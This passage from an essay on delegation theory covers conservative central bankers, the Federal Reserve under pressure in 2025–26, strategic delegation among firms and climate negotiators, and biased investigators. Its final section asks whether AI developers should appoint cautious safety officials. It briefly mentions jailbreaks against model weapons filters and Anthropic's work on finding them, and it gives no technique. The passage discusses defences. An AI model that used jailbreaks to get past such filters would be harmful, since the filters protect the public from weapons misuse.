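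Careers are a second clue. Christopher Adolph's book *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013) traces the earlier jobs of central bankers in the industrial countries over several decades. Those who had worked in private banks tended to deliver lower inflation than those who had come up through government departments. Bankers may absorb a dislike of inflation at work, or some may hope to return to a bank and want to please their next employer. A government that wants a conservative delegate may not care which explanation is right if the job covers only inflation. It should care if the job also includes supervising banks, because a delegate who is strict about inflation to please banks may be lenient in supervising them.

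Adolph also found that governments of the left and the right tended to choose people whose careers suited their own views, as the ally principle predicts. Governments can recognise conservatives well enough to follow Rogoff's advice, but those that most need a conservative are not the most likely to appoint one.

### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

Recent events in the United States have tested a central bank's protection more directly than any cross-country comparison. The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors. They serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause", according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). If governors serve full terms, one seat falls vacant every two years, so a president who wants a different policy has to wait or force somebody out.

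President Trump still called for interest rates of 1% or less after the Federal Reserve had cut its rate six times between September 2024 and December 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *'Now We Should Lower Interest Rates,' Trump Says After Warsh Call* (2026). He attacked Jerome Powell, whom he had made chairman in his first term. The Justice Department investigated cost overruns on the renovation of the bank's headquarters and later dropped the matter, according to The Regulatory Review's *A New Era at the Federal Reserve?* Powell completed his term as chairman in May 2026 and then, unusually, stayed on as an ordinary governor. His seat runs until January 2028, and by keeping it he has denied the president a vacancy.

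In August 2025, Trump tried to dismiss another governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before joining the board. She denied them and sued, saying that he wanted her gone because of her views on interest rates. Two lower courts let her stay in office, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court did too, by five votes to four, holding that the president should have given her notice and a chance to answer the charges. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government's position would turn her protection into "little more than at-will employment" (Associated Press, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*, 2026).

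The Court did not decide whether the allegations would be sufficient cause, and a footnote allowed Trump to try again with a proper procedure. In October he set up a committee of three officials, including his chief economic adviser, to hear the case. The Los Angeles Times's *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported that Cook's lawyers said in November she would not attend. They called the outcome predetermined. In early December, about sixteen months after the president first tried to remove her, she was still in office and no court had made a final ruling.

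These events support the reply to McCallum, because the process was slow and public. But one more vote against Cook would have left her without the protection, and the majority relied on procedure. On the same day, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition and consumer protection, the Court allowed the president to dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will, although the law also protected the commission's members from dismissal without cause. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) attributes the difference to the Court's view that independent control of money has a long history in the United States. Similar legal protections therefore left one agency hard to override and the other easy to override. Posen would point to the financial sector, which has an obvious interest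 in the central bank. Zawya's *US Supreme Court says Fed is unique* noted that the possibility of Trump firing Powell had already unsettled markets in 2025. But the judges gave history as their reason, and the case cannot show whether a constituency influenced them.

Trump chose Kevin Warsh to succeed Powell as Federal Reserve chair, and Warsh took office on 22 May. Soon afterwards, Trump told an audience that rates would fall very quickly. They stayed the same in June and rose in September to between 3.75% and 4%, the first increase in three years. WSOC-TV's *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth* reports that investors expected another increase at the meeting of 8–9 December, since inflation was above the 2% target and apparently getting worse. Trump did not blame Warsh for the September increase, but he said that Warsh should have voted against it.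 The two men have spoken several times since May, and the calls Trump has revealed do not appear in the Federal Reserve's published calendars, according to The Straits Times's *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026).

So far the pressure has not visibly lowered interest rates, but that is weak evidence that it has had no effect. In Lohmann's model, a delegate under threat gives way just enough to avoid dismissal, and in Halac and Yared's, nobody outside the bank can observe the pressure. A committee that raised rates in September might have raised them in June if the president had kept quiet. The committee's structure also offers protection, because the chairman has one vote out of twelve. Krishna Guha of the research firm Evercore ISI, quoted in The Straits Times's *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*, thought Trump blamed a hostile board for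 restricting his chairman. That would give Trump a reason to try to fire Cook, although she has always voted with the majority.

Warsh's appointment is also a small test of whether people can recognise a conservative central banker. He had a reputation for severity and had warned against low interest rates even during the financial crisis of 2008, yet Trump expected lower rates from his appointment. The committee's decisions since May fit Warsh's record better than Trump's prediction, though a few meetings are little evidence of one member's preferences. Rogoff's principal appoints a strict banker because it foresees its own temptation, whereas Trump, if he has appointed a conservative, did so by mistake.

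## Does a cautious delegate help against rivals?

A principal that trusts its own later choices may still want a delegate unlike itself, because other people act on what they expect the delegate to do. Thomas Schelling developed this idea in a 1956 essay and in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose the owner of a house would accept $300,000 for it but hires an agent with irreversible instructions to refuse anything below $320,000. A buyer who knows about the instructions and thinks the house is worth more than $320,000 has to pay that price to get it. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* lists salespeople, lawyers and athletes' agents as everyday examples of such delegates.

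Strategic delegation means choosing a delegate whose aims differ from one's own in order to change how other parties behave. The better choice may be a more cautious delegate or a more reckless one, depending on how the other parties respond.

### How the rival responds

Let the principal's payoff be U(a, b), where a is its own speed in some contest and b is a rival's. The principal appoints a delegate whose aims differ from its own by a small amount d, and the rival can see whom it has appointed. The delegate's aims change a, and the change in a then changes b. The total effect on the principal is

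dU/dd = (∂U/∂a)(da/dd) + (∂U/∂b)(db/da)(da/dd).

When d = 0, the delegate shares the principal's aims and chooses the best speed given what the rival is doing, so ∂U/∂a is zero and the first term disappears. This is the same envelope argument as in Rogoff's model. A small change in the delegate's aims therefore affects the principal only through the rival's response.

Suppose rivals' speed hurts the principal. If rivals slow down when they see the principal slow down, the principal gains by appointing a delegate slightly more cautious than itself. If they speed up instead, it gains by appointing a slightly more reckless one. If they don't react, it does best with a delegate who shares its aims, so the ally principle holds. Economists call the two sides' choices strategic complements in the first case and strategic substitutes in the second. The case for cautious safety officials at AI developers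 depends partly on whether rival developers would respond to a slowdown by slowing down or speeding up.

Rogoff's conservative banker passes the same test, with wage setters in the place of the rival.

### Two firms choosing how much to produce

John Vickers worked out the standard example in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, reached similar results with slightly different contracts. Two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as their total output rises. Let the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the cost of making one unit be 1. If the firms produce q and q′, each earns 1 − q − q′ on every unit, so the first firm's profit is

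q(1 − q − q′).

A manager who maximises profit produces (1 − q′)/2, where q′ is the output expected from the rival. The firm therefore produces less when it expects its rival to produce more, which makes outputs strategic substitutes. With two such managers, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9.

Suppose the owner of firm A now pays its manager a bonus for every unit sold, on top of a share of the profit. The manager behaves as if each unit cost less to make, and produces more. Firm B's manager knows this and produces less. The best bonus for A is 1/4 per unit, which raises its output to 1/2 and reduces B's to 1/4. If both owners offer bonuses, each chooses 1/5 per unit.

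| Who has an aggressive manager | Output of A | Output of B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 (0.111) | 1/9 (0.111) |
| Only A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 (0.125) | 1/16 (0.063) |
| Both firms | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/25 (0.080) | 2/25 (0.080) |

A small bonus illustrates the envelope argument. If firm B kept its output at 1/3, a bonus of 0.04 per unit would reduce firm A's profit by only 0.0004, because A's manager would produce slightly too much. But B cuts its output in response, and A's profit rises by 0.0041. A charge of 0.04 per unit makes A's manager more cautious, but B then expands and A's profit falls by 0.0048.

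The owners face a prisoners' dilemma. Both would earn more if neither used a bonus, but either would lose profit by dropping the bonus alone. If B's owner went back to a profit-maximising manager while A kept its bonus of 1/5, B's profit would fall from 0.080 to 0.071. Customers gain from the bonuses because total output rises from 2/3 to 4/5, which lowers the price.

The incentive to distort a manager's aims is strongest with few rivals, though a monopolist has no such incentive because it has no rivals to influence. In this example, the bonus is 1/5 per unit with two or three firms but about 0.09 with ten, and Fershtman and Judd prove that it approaches zero as the number of firms grows.

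Owners could instead order their managers to produce a fixed amount. Fershtman and Judd point out that if owners could foresee market conditions perfectly, this would return them to profits of 1/9 each. Owners who cannot foresee market conditions want a manager who can respond to news, and that manager's aims affect how the rival behaves. But uncertainty about costs also makes it a little more expensive to distort a manager's aims, much as shocks do in Rogoff's model. If the highest price is 2 and the average unit cost is 1, owners who know the cost put a weight of 0.80 on profit and the rest on sales revenue. If each firm's cost varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the weight on profit rises to 0.82.

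### Two firms choosing prices

The result reverses when firms sell slightly different products and compete on price. Suppose a firm that charges p while its rival charges p′ sells 1 − p + p′/2 units, and production costs nothing. A firm can profitably raise its price when its rival does, so prices are strategic complements. Each owner now wants a softer manager, one who minds losing customers less than the owner does.

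With profit-maximising managers, both firms charge 0.67 and earn 0.444. If only firm A appoints a softer manager, it charges 0.71 and B raises its price to 0.68. A's profit rises to 0.446 and B's to 0.460, so B gains more from A's restraint than A does. If both appoint softer managers, both charge 0.73 and earn 0.463, at customers' expense. Sklivas concludes that delegation moves quantity competition towards perfect competition and price competition towards collusion.

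Even the type of competition does not always determine whether a cautious delegate helps. Fanti and Scrimitore (2017), in *The endogeneous choice of delegation in a duopoly with outsourcing*, study two firms, one of which sells the other an essential input, as some telephone and railway companies do. In this setting, delegation raises both firms' profits when they compete on quantity and lowers them when they compete on price. The supplier loses customers when its rival sells more, but it also sells the rival more of the input, so the rival's success may not hurt it.

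An owner can hire a manager who already has the desired preferences instead of writing an unusual contract. Fershtman and Judd note that an owner who wants heavy advertising can hire somebody known to favour it, much as Rogoff's principal hires a conservative central banker.

### Negotiators who care less about the environment

Clean air and a stable climate are shared goods because one country's efforts benefit every country. Safety is also a shared good when an accident in one place would harm people everywhere. Less caution can be an advantage here because one party's care reduces the value of extra care by the others.

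To see how, suppose that avoiding all damage would take a total cut in pollution of 1, which two countries must share. A country that cuts e while the other cuts e′ suffers a loss of

½e² + ½(1 − e − e′)².

The first term is the cost to a country of its own cut, and the second is the damage from the pollution that remains. A like-minded delegate makes up half of whatever the other country leaves undone. If both countries appoint one, each cuts 1/3 and loses 0.111. If one country instead appoints a delegate who cares half as much about the damage as it does, that delegate cuts only 0.2 and the other country raises its cut to 0.4. The first country then loses 0.100 and the other loses 0.160. If both countries appoint delegates strategically, each chooses one with about 62% of its own concern about the damage. Each cut falls to 0.28, and each country loses 0.138. If an agreement bound both countries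 to cut 0.4, each would lose only 0.100.

The result depends on damage that rises at an increasing rate, so that a country has less reason to cut emissions when the other has already cut a lot. If every tonne did the same harm, neither country's cuts would depend on the other's. *Strategic Delegation and International Permit Markets* (Habla and Winkler, 2017) assumes this kind of constant harm. When each country issues emission permits for use only at home, principals appoint delegates who share their preferences. When firms can trade permits across the border, extra permits from one country affect the price in both, and each country issues fewer permits when the other issues more. Principals then appoint delegates who care less about the environment than they do. Total emissions are higher than they would be without delegation, and at least one country finds the linked market less attractive.

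For some kinds of safety, appointing a cautious delegate gives others more reason to be careful. If a row of dykes protects a valley and the lowest one determines whether it floods, raising my dyke is worthwhile only if my neighbours raise theirs, so a neighbour who sees me appoint a cautious engineer has more reason to build. In *The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets*, Arvaniti and Habla (2020) summarise earlier work by Hattori, which found that voters elect a less green politician when countries' policies are strategic substitutes and a greener one when they are complements, like the dykes. They also report a finding by Roelfsema that voters may choose a politician greener than themselves if strict rules at home would otherwise drive polluting firms abroad. This result requires voters to care enough about the environment relative to profits, and it fails for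 greenhouse gases, which do the same harm wherever they come from.

Negotiation gives voters a further reason to choose a delegate who cares less about pollution than they do. If talks fail, each country falls back on its own policy. Such a delegate has less to lose from failure, so the other side has to offer more to get an agreement. Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International environmental agreements and strategic voting*, find that voters therefore support candidates less green than themselves. When pollution spreads evenly over the world, the elected politicians ignore the environment altogether and the agreement achieves nothing. Voters may even be better off if their governments cannot bargain at all.

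Arvaniti and Habla trace this extreme result to the assumption that each extra tonne of cuts costs the same as the last. When further cuts become steadily more expensive, as they probably do, delegates keep some concern for the environment, and an agreement lowers total emissions compared with no agreement, though one country may still end up worse off. Being able to sell permits abroad gives principals an extra reason to send indifferent delegates, so Arvaniti and Habla think an agreement on caps that countries cannot trade is often more promising.

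They assume that the delegates stay in charge of national policy if talks fail. If the principals took back control instead, an agreement could not leave a principal worse off than having none, because the principal would set the fallback policy itself. Other arrangements also affect the result. Spycher and Winkler find that when delegates decide both whether to join a treaty and how much to emit, countries can reach the best outcome for their principals. *Does Strategic Voting Undermine the Success of an International Environmental Agreement?* finds that, of two unequal countries, one elects a greener government than its median voter wants and the other a less green one, but the treaty still increases emission cuts. More recently, Spycher modelled treaties that must survive domestic elections. In that model, voters have a strategic reason to favour governments that care little about the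 environment, since these can push the burden of cutting emissions onto other countries.

Evidence that governments behave like this is weak. Arvaniti and Habla mention President Trump's choice of a coal lobbyist for an environmental post. Habla and Winkler mention Miguel Arias Cañete, a politician with family links to the oil industry who became the European Union's climate commissioner in 2014. Other countries would have been able to see both appointments. But a government that cares little about climate change would also appoint such a person under the ally principle. Evidence for strategic delegation would have to show that the delegate was less green than the principal.

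### When rivals cannot see the mandate

In all these examples the rival knows what the delegate wants. Suppose instead that firm B cannot see the contract that A's owner gives its manager. If B expects an aggressive manager who will produce 1/2, it produces 1/4. But A's best output against 1/4 is 3/8, which would raise its profit from 0.125 to 0.141, so the owner would secretly tell the manager to be less aggressive. Because B can anticipate this, the only expectation that proves correct is that A will produce 1/3, and the bonus gives A no advantage.

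Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proves a general version of this. He assumes that everybody knows some contract would solve the ordinary problems between a principal and a delegate, such as getting the delegate to work hard, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Under these conditions, a secret contract cannot change which outcomes are possible in equilibrium. Katz notes that the conditions usually don't hold in practice. A contract may include terms that exist only to motivate the delegate or share risk, and rivals who know why such terms are needed may respond to them.

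A published mandate helps little if the principal can quietly change it later. Once B has committed to producing 1/4, A's owner would like to cancel the bonus. McCallum raised the same objection to central bank independence. *Commitments with Third Parties* shows that a principal does better with an agent than alone only if it can cut off communication with the agent afterwards, or between the agent and the opponent.

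Delegation can still give an advantage when the delegate's contract is secret. In *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, Koçkesen and Ok (2002) consider a rival who can see that the principal has hired a delegate but cannot see the terms. In their example, a proposer makes one of two offers. The low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and the high offer gives the proposer $1 and the responder $5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who acts alone will accept the low offer, since $1 is better than nothing, so the proposer makes it.

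The responder can instead hire a delegate, for a total cost of less than $4, and pay the delegate only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one. If the proposer could see this contract, it would make the high offer. If it can't, the low offer is the better gamble when it believes there is at least a one in five chance that the delegate's contract rewards accepting that offer. So there is an equilibrium in which the responder doesn't hire anyone, because the proposer would suspect that the delegate was being paid to accept the low offer.

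Koçkesen and Ok find that suspicion unreasonable. Nobody would pay a delegate to accept an offer that they could accept for nothing, so the proposer should infer from the delegate's presence that the contract is tough. They prove that if the proposer's beliefs are restricted in this way and the hiring cost is low enough, the principal will delegate whenever doing so can bring it a better outcome. The argument holds only if the principal and delegate cannot renegotiate the contract. It is also weaker when the principal needed to hire somebody anyway, for instance because it lacked time or expertise, since the appointment then reveals less about the delegate's instructions.

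Delegates can also be too tough for the principal's good. In *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, a seller who commits its agent to a minimum price gains substantially, but loses the sale when the buyer values the good at less than that price. *Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2021) shows that the principal can also lose by keeping control. In its model, a president decides in each round whether to let a diplomat negotiate, and the diplomat knows how costly an agreement would be but the president does not. The president does strictly worse than if she could hand over the talks permanently. When the diplomat's interests move closer to hers, the gain goes to the foreign government.

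### Laboratory tests

Experiments give the theory limited support. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, had participants act as owners and managers in a quantity-setting duopoly. Owners could reward their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales. In theory they should have chosen the bonus, but they rarely did. Huck and colleagues consider this rational, because managers with different contracts did not behave as the theory requires. A bonus is worth paying only if the rival's manager responds by cutting output, and a person who sees a rival taking market share may prefer to fight back.

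In another quantity-setting experiment, by Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzís and colleagues, owners could reward managers either for a mixture of profit and revenue or for outperforming the rival firm. They chose the second option more often, as the researchers' model predicts. Output moved in the expected direction when contracts changed but tended to be higher than predicted. Owners also distorted their managers' aims less than would be optimal in theory.

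Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested delegates in an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Proposers who used a delegate obtained a larger share, although the delegate did not commit them to anything. Responders whose delegation was unobserved obtained a smaller share, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a harsh offer. Koçkesen and Ok rely on the opposite inference. A principal who wants others to believe its delegate is tough would do better to publish the mandate than to expect them to infer it.

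## Does a delegate with a different bias find out more?

So far the delegate has learned the facts without effort. Rogoff's central banker, for instance, sees the shock directly. But often somebody has to investigate, and a delegate who already agrees with the principal may see little point in doing so. This is a third reason to appoint somebody unlike oneself, and it concerns the delegate's own effort, whereas the commitment problem and rivalry both concerned what other people expect.

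### When the delegate already knows the facts

Without the digging, the ally principle holds, and any bias in the delegate does harm. Suppose a city appoints an inspector to set the weight limit for a bridge. The right limit is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only the inspector knows it. The inspector would like every limit to be higher than the city wants by a fixed amount β. The city can't check the facts, but it can forbid very high limits, and its best cap is 1 − β. Its average squared error is then

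β² − 4β³/3.

This is zero with an unbiased inspector and 0.009 when β = 0.1. It reaches 0.083 at β = 0.5, where the city would do just as well by setting the limit at ½ itself. Ball and Gao (2024), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace this problem to work by Bengt Holmström in 1977.

### A test that costs effort

Now suppose the city must decide whether to open the bridge at all, and nobody yet knows whether it is sound. A right decision is worth 1 to both the city and the inspector, and a wrong one is worth 0. The city thinks there is a 70% chance that the bridge is sound. The inspector can run a test that shows for certain whether it is, but the effort lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.35 and does not affect the city's. The example follows the simplest model in *Optimally Biased Expertise*.

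An inspector who agrees with the city sees a 70% chance of being right if they open the bridge untested. The test would raise that chance by only 0.30, so the inspector skips it. An inspector who puts that chance at 60% expects the test to add 0.40 and runs it, so the city is certain to get the right decision.

However, the city does not want an inspector who is too pessimistic. An inspector who thinks the bridge has only a 20% chance of being sound is as sure of the answer as one who thinks it has an 80% chance, and so closes the bridge without testing it. The city thinks there is only a 30% chance that closing it is right. Inspectors run the test only if they put the chance that the bridge is sound between 35% and 65%.

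Doubt makes a difference only when the test costs between 0.30 and 0.50. The like-minded inspector also runs the test if it costs less than that, and nobody runs it if it costs more. The result also depends on who bears the cost. The test is worth 0.30 to the city, less than the 0.35 it costs the inspector, so the city would want the inspector to skip it if the city bore the cost. The argument therefore fits private effort, such as careful reading, better than a test that keeps the bridge shut for months.

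### How much doubt is best

A real inspector can investigate more or less thoroughly, and can look harder for one answer than for another. In the full model, the delegate may choose any investigation, but its payoff falls in proportion to the uncertainty the investigation removes. The table applies the model's formulas to the bridge, with the payoff falling by 0.91 per unit of uncertainty removed. The last column uses the city's belief that the bridge is 70% likely to be sound.

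| Inspector's initial belief that the bridge is sound | Chance of opening a sound bridge | Chance of closing an unsafe bridge | Chance of a right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (same as the city) | 96% | 25% | 75% |
| 60% | 88% | 56% | 78% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 40% | 56% | 88% | 66% |

The like-minded inspector spends little effort on a possibility that seems unlikely and misses three quarters of the unsafe bridges. The inspector who starts at 50% learns the most but closes too many sound bridges, so the city does no better than with the like-minded one. The best inspector starts somewhere between the two. In general, the delegate's odds should be the square root of the principal's. A principal at 70% should choose a delegate at about 60%, and a principal at 90%, whose odds are 9 to 1, should choose one at 75%, whose odds are 3 to 1.

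Under this rule, the best delegate is not always the one who investigates most. If the city were 95% sure that the bridge was sound, its best inspector would be about 81% sure and, at this cost, would open the bridge without investigating. An undecided inspector would investigate but would be right only 75% of the time.

With more than two options, a more doubtful delegate also considers at least as many of them as a like-minded one. Suppose a crack has three possible causes, each with its own repair, and the city thinks their chances are 55%, 30% and 15%. An inspector who shares these estimates never considers the third cause. The best inspector for the city to appoint finds learning equally difficult but starts from about 44%, 33% and 23%, and considers all three.

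Rogoff's principal regrets its delegate's decisions, but the city has no reason to overrule the best inspector. When the inspector at 60% recommends closing the bridge, the city, knowing how the inspector works, thinks there is a 66% chance that the bridge is unsafe. The city could therefore keep the final decision and get the same result. If the inspector at 40% recommended closing the bridge, the city would think it was probably sound and open it. This agreement between the city and the best inspector depends on decisions being simply right or wrong. If the city were choosing a weight limit, it would want to adjust the inspector's figure a little.

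### Making ignorance uncomfortable

In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, the principal never gains by forbidding an option. Ball and Gao reach a different conclusion in a model where the decision is a number, such as the weight limit. Their delegate chooses how hard to work. Working harder raises the chance of learning exactly the right limit, but a delegate who fails learns nothing. The principal cannot see the effort or whether it succeeded, and can only decide in advance which limits to allow.

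An inspector who has learned nothing prefers a limit in the middle. If the city forbids limits near the middle, learning nothing becomes worse for the inspector, who therefore works harder. But an unbiased inspector prefers the same limit as the city, so the ban hurts the city too. If the city forbids everything between 0.4 and 0.6, an unbiased inspector who has learned nothing sets a limit of 0.4, which adds 0.01 to the city's expected squared error.

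Suppose the inspector instead wants every limit to be 0.04 higher than the city does. The city can raise the forbidden range to 0.44–0.64, which gives this inspector exactly the same reason to work. After a failure, the inspector sets 0.44 (assuming that an indifferent inspector picks the lower limit), and the added error is 0.0036. After a success, the inspector sets the limit 0.04 too high, which adds 0.0016. If the inspector succeeds 60% of the time, the average added error is 0.0040 with the unbiased inspector and 0.0024 with the biased one. With a bias of 0.1, the average is 0.0060, which is worse than with no bias.

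The biased inspector works no harder than the unbiased one, but the city gives up less to motivate the biased one. Ball and Gao prove that a slightly biased inspector serves the city better than an unbiased one if the right decision is distributed symmetrically, losses grow with the square of the error, and investigating is not too burdensome. In their main example, the best bias never exceeds about 0.045, although delegating to an informed inspector is worthwhile for any bias up to 0.5. The largest gain they report is less than 1% of the error the city would make by deciding alone. Because the problem is symmetric, a bias towards low limits would work as well as one towards high limits, so caution has no special advantage.

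The city must also be able to keep to its ban. An unbiased inspector who has learned nothing would ask to set 0.5, and the city would prefer that too. If inspectors expect the city to give in, the ban won't make them work harder, which is the commitment problem again.

### Advisers who have to persuade

In the models so far, the delegate either decides or makes a recommendation that the principal follows. In *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik studied an adviser who gathers evidence for a principal with different beliefs, and the principal then decides. According to *Optimally Biased Expertise*, they found that an adviser who disagrees with the principal can gather more information because of the need to persuade.

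In the bridge example, the city will open the bridge unless somebody proves that it is unsafe. An adviser who shares the city's belief expects the test to change the decision 30% of the time, so the test is worth 0.30 to them. An adviser who thinks the bridge is 90% likely to be unsafe expects the test to change the decision 90% of the time, and would run even a very costly one. If the city let this second adviser decide, they would close the bridge without testing it, because they would expect a test to change their decision only 10% of the time. Strong disagreement with the city therefore makes a person more willing to investigate as an adviser but less willing as the decision-maker.

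The result may depend on how Che and Kartik model research: their adviser can raise the chance of learning the truth but can't choose what to look for. *Optimally Biased Expertise* suggests that an adviser who had that choice would probably gather different evidence rather than more.

### Waiting for news

Sometimes the facts arrive without investigation, and the principal has to decide how long to wait for them. Boleslavsky (2023), in *Waiting For Fake News*, considers a principal who can take a safe option or wait for news about a risky one, but an interested party may be able to fake good news. His examples include a prosecutor who depends on police evidence and an investor who depends on a start-up's prototype.

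Suppose a company can either drop a project, for a payoff of 0.6, or back it, for a payoff of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Without news, it would drop the project. Genuine news has a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and becomes steadily less likely to arrive after that, and the company discounts the future at 10% a year. The project team gets the same payoff as the company from backing the project but only 0.4 from dropping it. The team has a 20% chance of being able to fake good news without detection.

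For about a year the team fakes nothing, because it also wants to know the truth. After that, it may fake good news because it begins to fear that the company will drop the project. This gives the company less reason to wait, so it may drop the project at any moment. It will certainly have stopped waiting by 2.3 years. The company's expected payoff is 0.656, compared with 0.665 if the team could not fake news.

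The company can improve on this by handing the decision to a delegate who cares slightly less about the safe option. If the delegate values dropping the project at 0.58, the team has less to fear and starts faking only after 1.3 years, and the company's payoff rises to 0.658. If the delegate is more cautious and values dropping it at 0.62, the faking starts after about 0.7 years and the payoff falls to 0.653. Boleslavsky proves that a slightly less cautious delegate always helps if faking is not too likely, and that the company will not want to overrule the delegate. A delegate who cares much less about the safe option may do harm by waiting too long.

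The gain in this example is small, but it comes from appointing a delegate less cautious than the principal. A principal who relies on evidence from an interested party may get worse evidence by appointing a delegate the party expects to refuse.

### Distrusting one's own evidence

A delegate who is unsure of the answer is different from one who doubts the evidence after seeing it. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) studies the second kind. In its model, the delegate receives evidence without effort, and the principal chooses among candidates who differ in how much they trust that evidence.

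One of his examples is a nuclear plant's risk manager, who wants the same precautions as the director when the danger is high but fewer when it is low. Suppose low and high danger are equally likely, and the director wants precautions of 4 when the danger is low and 10 when it is high, while the manager wants 2 and 10. The evidence points to the right level of danger 80% of the time. When it points to low danger, a manager who reads it correctly sets precautions 1.6 below what the director would choose on the same evidence. When it points to high danger, the shortfall is 0.4. A manager who believes the evidence is right only 72.5% of the time reacts less to it, and the shortfall is 1.0 in both cases. The director prefers the second manager, because the average squared shortfall is 1.00 instead of 1.36.

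But a manager who ignores the evidence completely always sets precautions at 6. The director, without any evidence, would choose 7 and do better. Espitia proves that extreme underconfidence never justifies delegating to somebody whose aims are biased on average, because the principal would accept the bias without getting any use of the evidence. In other jobs the best delegate is overconfident, for example where a manager is reluctant to give a poor performer a low reward.

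### Doubt is different from a preference for refusing

These models support appointing a delegate who is moderately less certain than the principal about the right answer, but not one with a general preference for saying no. This support is theoretical and does not come from observations of real delegates.

A delegate who is cautious in Rogoff's sense can still be a good investigator. Suppose the inspector agrees with the city that the bridge is 70% likely to be sound but minds opening an unsafe bridge twice as much. For the inspector, the expected cost is 0.6 for opening the bridge untested and 0.7 for closing it untested. Both exceed the 0.35 cost of the earlier test, so the inspector runs it.

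Now suppose the inspector also minds closing a sound bridge only a tenth as much as the city does. Closing the bridge untested gives the inspector an expected loss of only 0.07, so the inspector closes it and learns nothing. The city would do better to keep the decision and use the inspector as an adviser. The inspector could then get the bridge closed only by proving it unsafe, and so would run the test.

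## Should AI developers appoint safety officials more cautious than their leaders?

Like the city choosing a bridge inspector, the leaders of an AI developer can give the power to stop a model to somebody who weighs the risks as they do or to somebody more cautious. The leaders are the principal, and the delegate is a safety official, meaning a person or body with formal authority over whether an AI model is trained or released to the public. The temptation k comes late, when the company has already paid for training and a rival is about to launch something similar. The shock u could be a valuable new use, a danger found in testing or a rival's sudden release.

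Rogoff's banker helps only because wage setters sign contracts according to what they expect the banker to do. It is harder to find anyone in their position in AI development.

### Who acts on the expectation that the company will give in?

An AI company's rivals might order chips and fix their schedules months in advance, based on how hard they expect the company to push. Let r be the risk the company takes to release early, rᵉ the risk its rivals expected, and u a random shock. The company's lead is then r − rᵉ + u, which has the same form as the inflation model, so the worked example applies here too. Appointing an official who puts a weight of 3.24 on risk leads rivals to plan for a slower race, and the company's loss falls from 2.50 to 1.73.

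If the rivals ignore who is in charge, the lead is r + u. Like-minded leaders then have a loss of 1.00, and appointing the same cautious official raises it to 1.28. The evidence on how rivals would react is thin and not encouraging. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains the rewrite he led of the safety policy at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

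A legislature may also put off passing a law if it trusts a company to hold back dangerous models. The company therefore gains from an official whom legislators believe to be strict, but the public gains only if the official really is strict. An official who only looks strict could delay the law and leave the public worse off than if the company had appointed nobody.

Customers and investors fit Rogoff's model less well. Few customers would pay less today because they expect a careless release next year. Investors commit money early, but in the hope of a release, so they would invest less if they thought a strict official might block it. Rogoff's principal does not face this problem.

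### Staff who wait to see whether a rule will bite

The company's own teams are the closest match to the wage setters, and their situation resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain. Suppose safeguards for a new model cost 2 to prepare on time, waiting for late ones costs 10, and releasing the model without them does expected harm of 6. Leaders with a finished but unprotected model will release it, since 6 is less than 10. Teams that foresee this will work on products instead of safeguards, and the company will lose 6 instead of 2. An official who gives the harm twice as much weight would count it as 12 and wait for the safeguards. Teams that foresee this will prepare the safeguards on time to avoid causing a delay, so the official never has to refuse a release.

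The arrangement fails if nobody could have built the safeguards in time. The teams then lose 2 on the attempt, and the official holds the model back, which loses another 10. If the chance of this is p, the expected loss is 2 + 10p, which is less than 6 only when p is below 40%.

Karnofsky describes a case in which Anthropic's policy required models with certain capabilities to be protected against jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse. The protection concerned chemical and biological weapons, and it needed work from engineers, staff who dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and partners who run the models on other platforms. Most of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy, and says researchers worked on the filters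 largely because of the pressure it created.

The next level of the policy implied a need to protect models from theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this within about two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. The urgency disappeared, and staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not take effect soon.

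Karnofsky doubts, however, that fear of a pause was the main factor in the successful case. He gives more credit to leadership's well-known public support for the goal, which meant that anyone who endangered the goal met resistance. If he is right, a public target may achieve much of what a strict official would. Anthropic set itself such a target in February 2026, which was to build a method of finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it succeeded on 6 October, almost three months early. The company chose the target and graded the result itself.

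### Weak will and harm to outsiders

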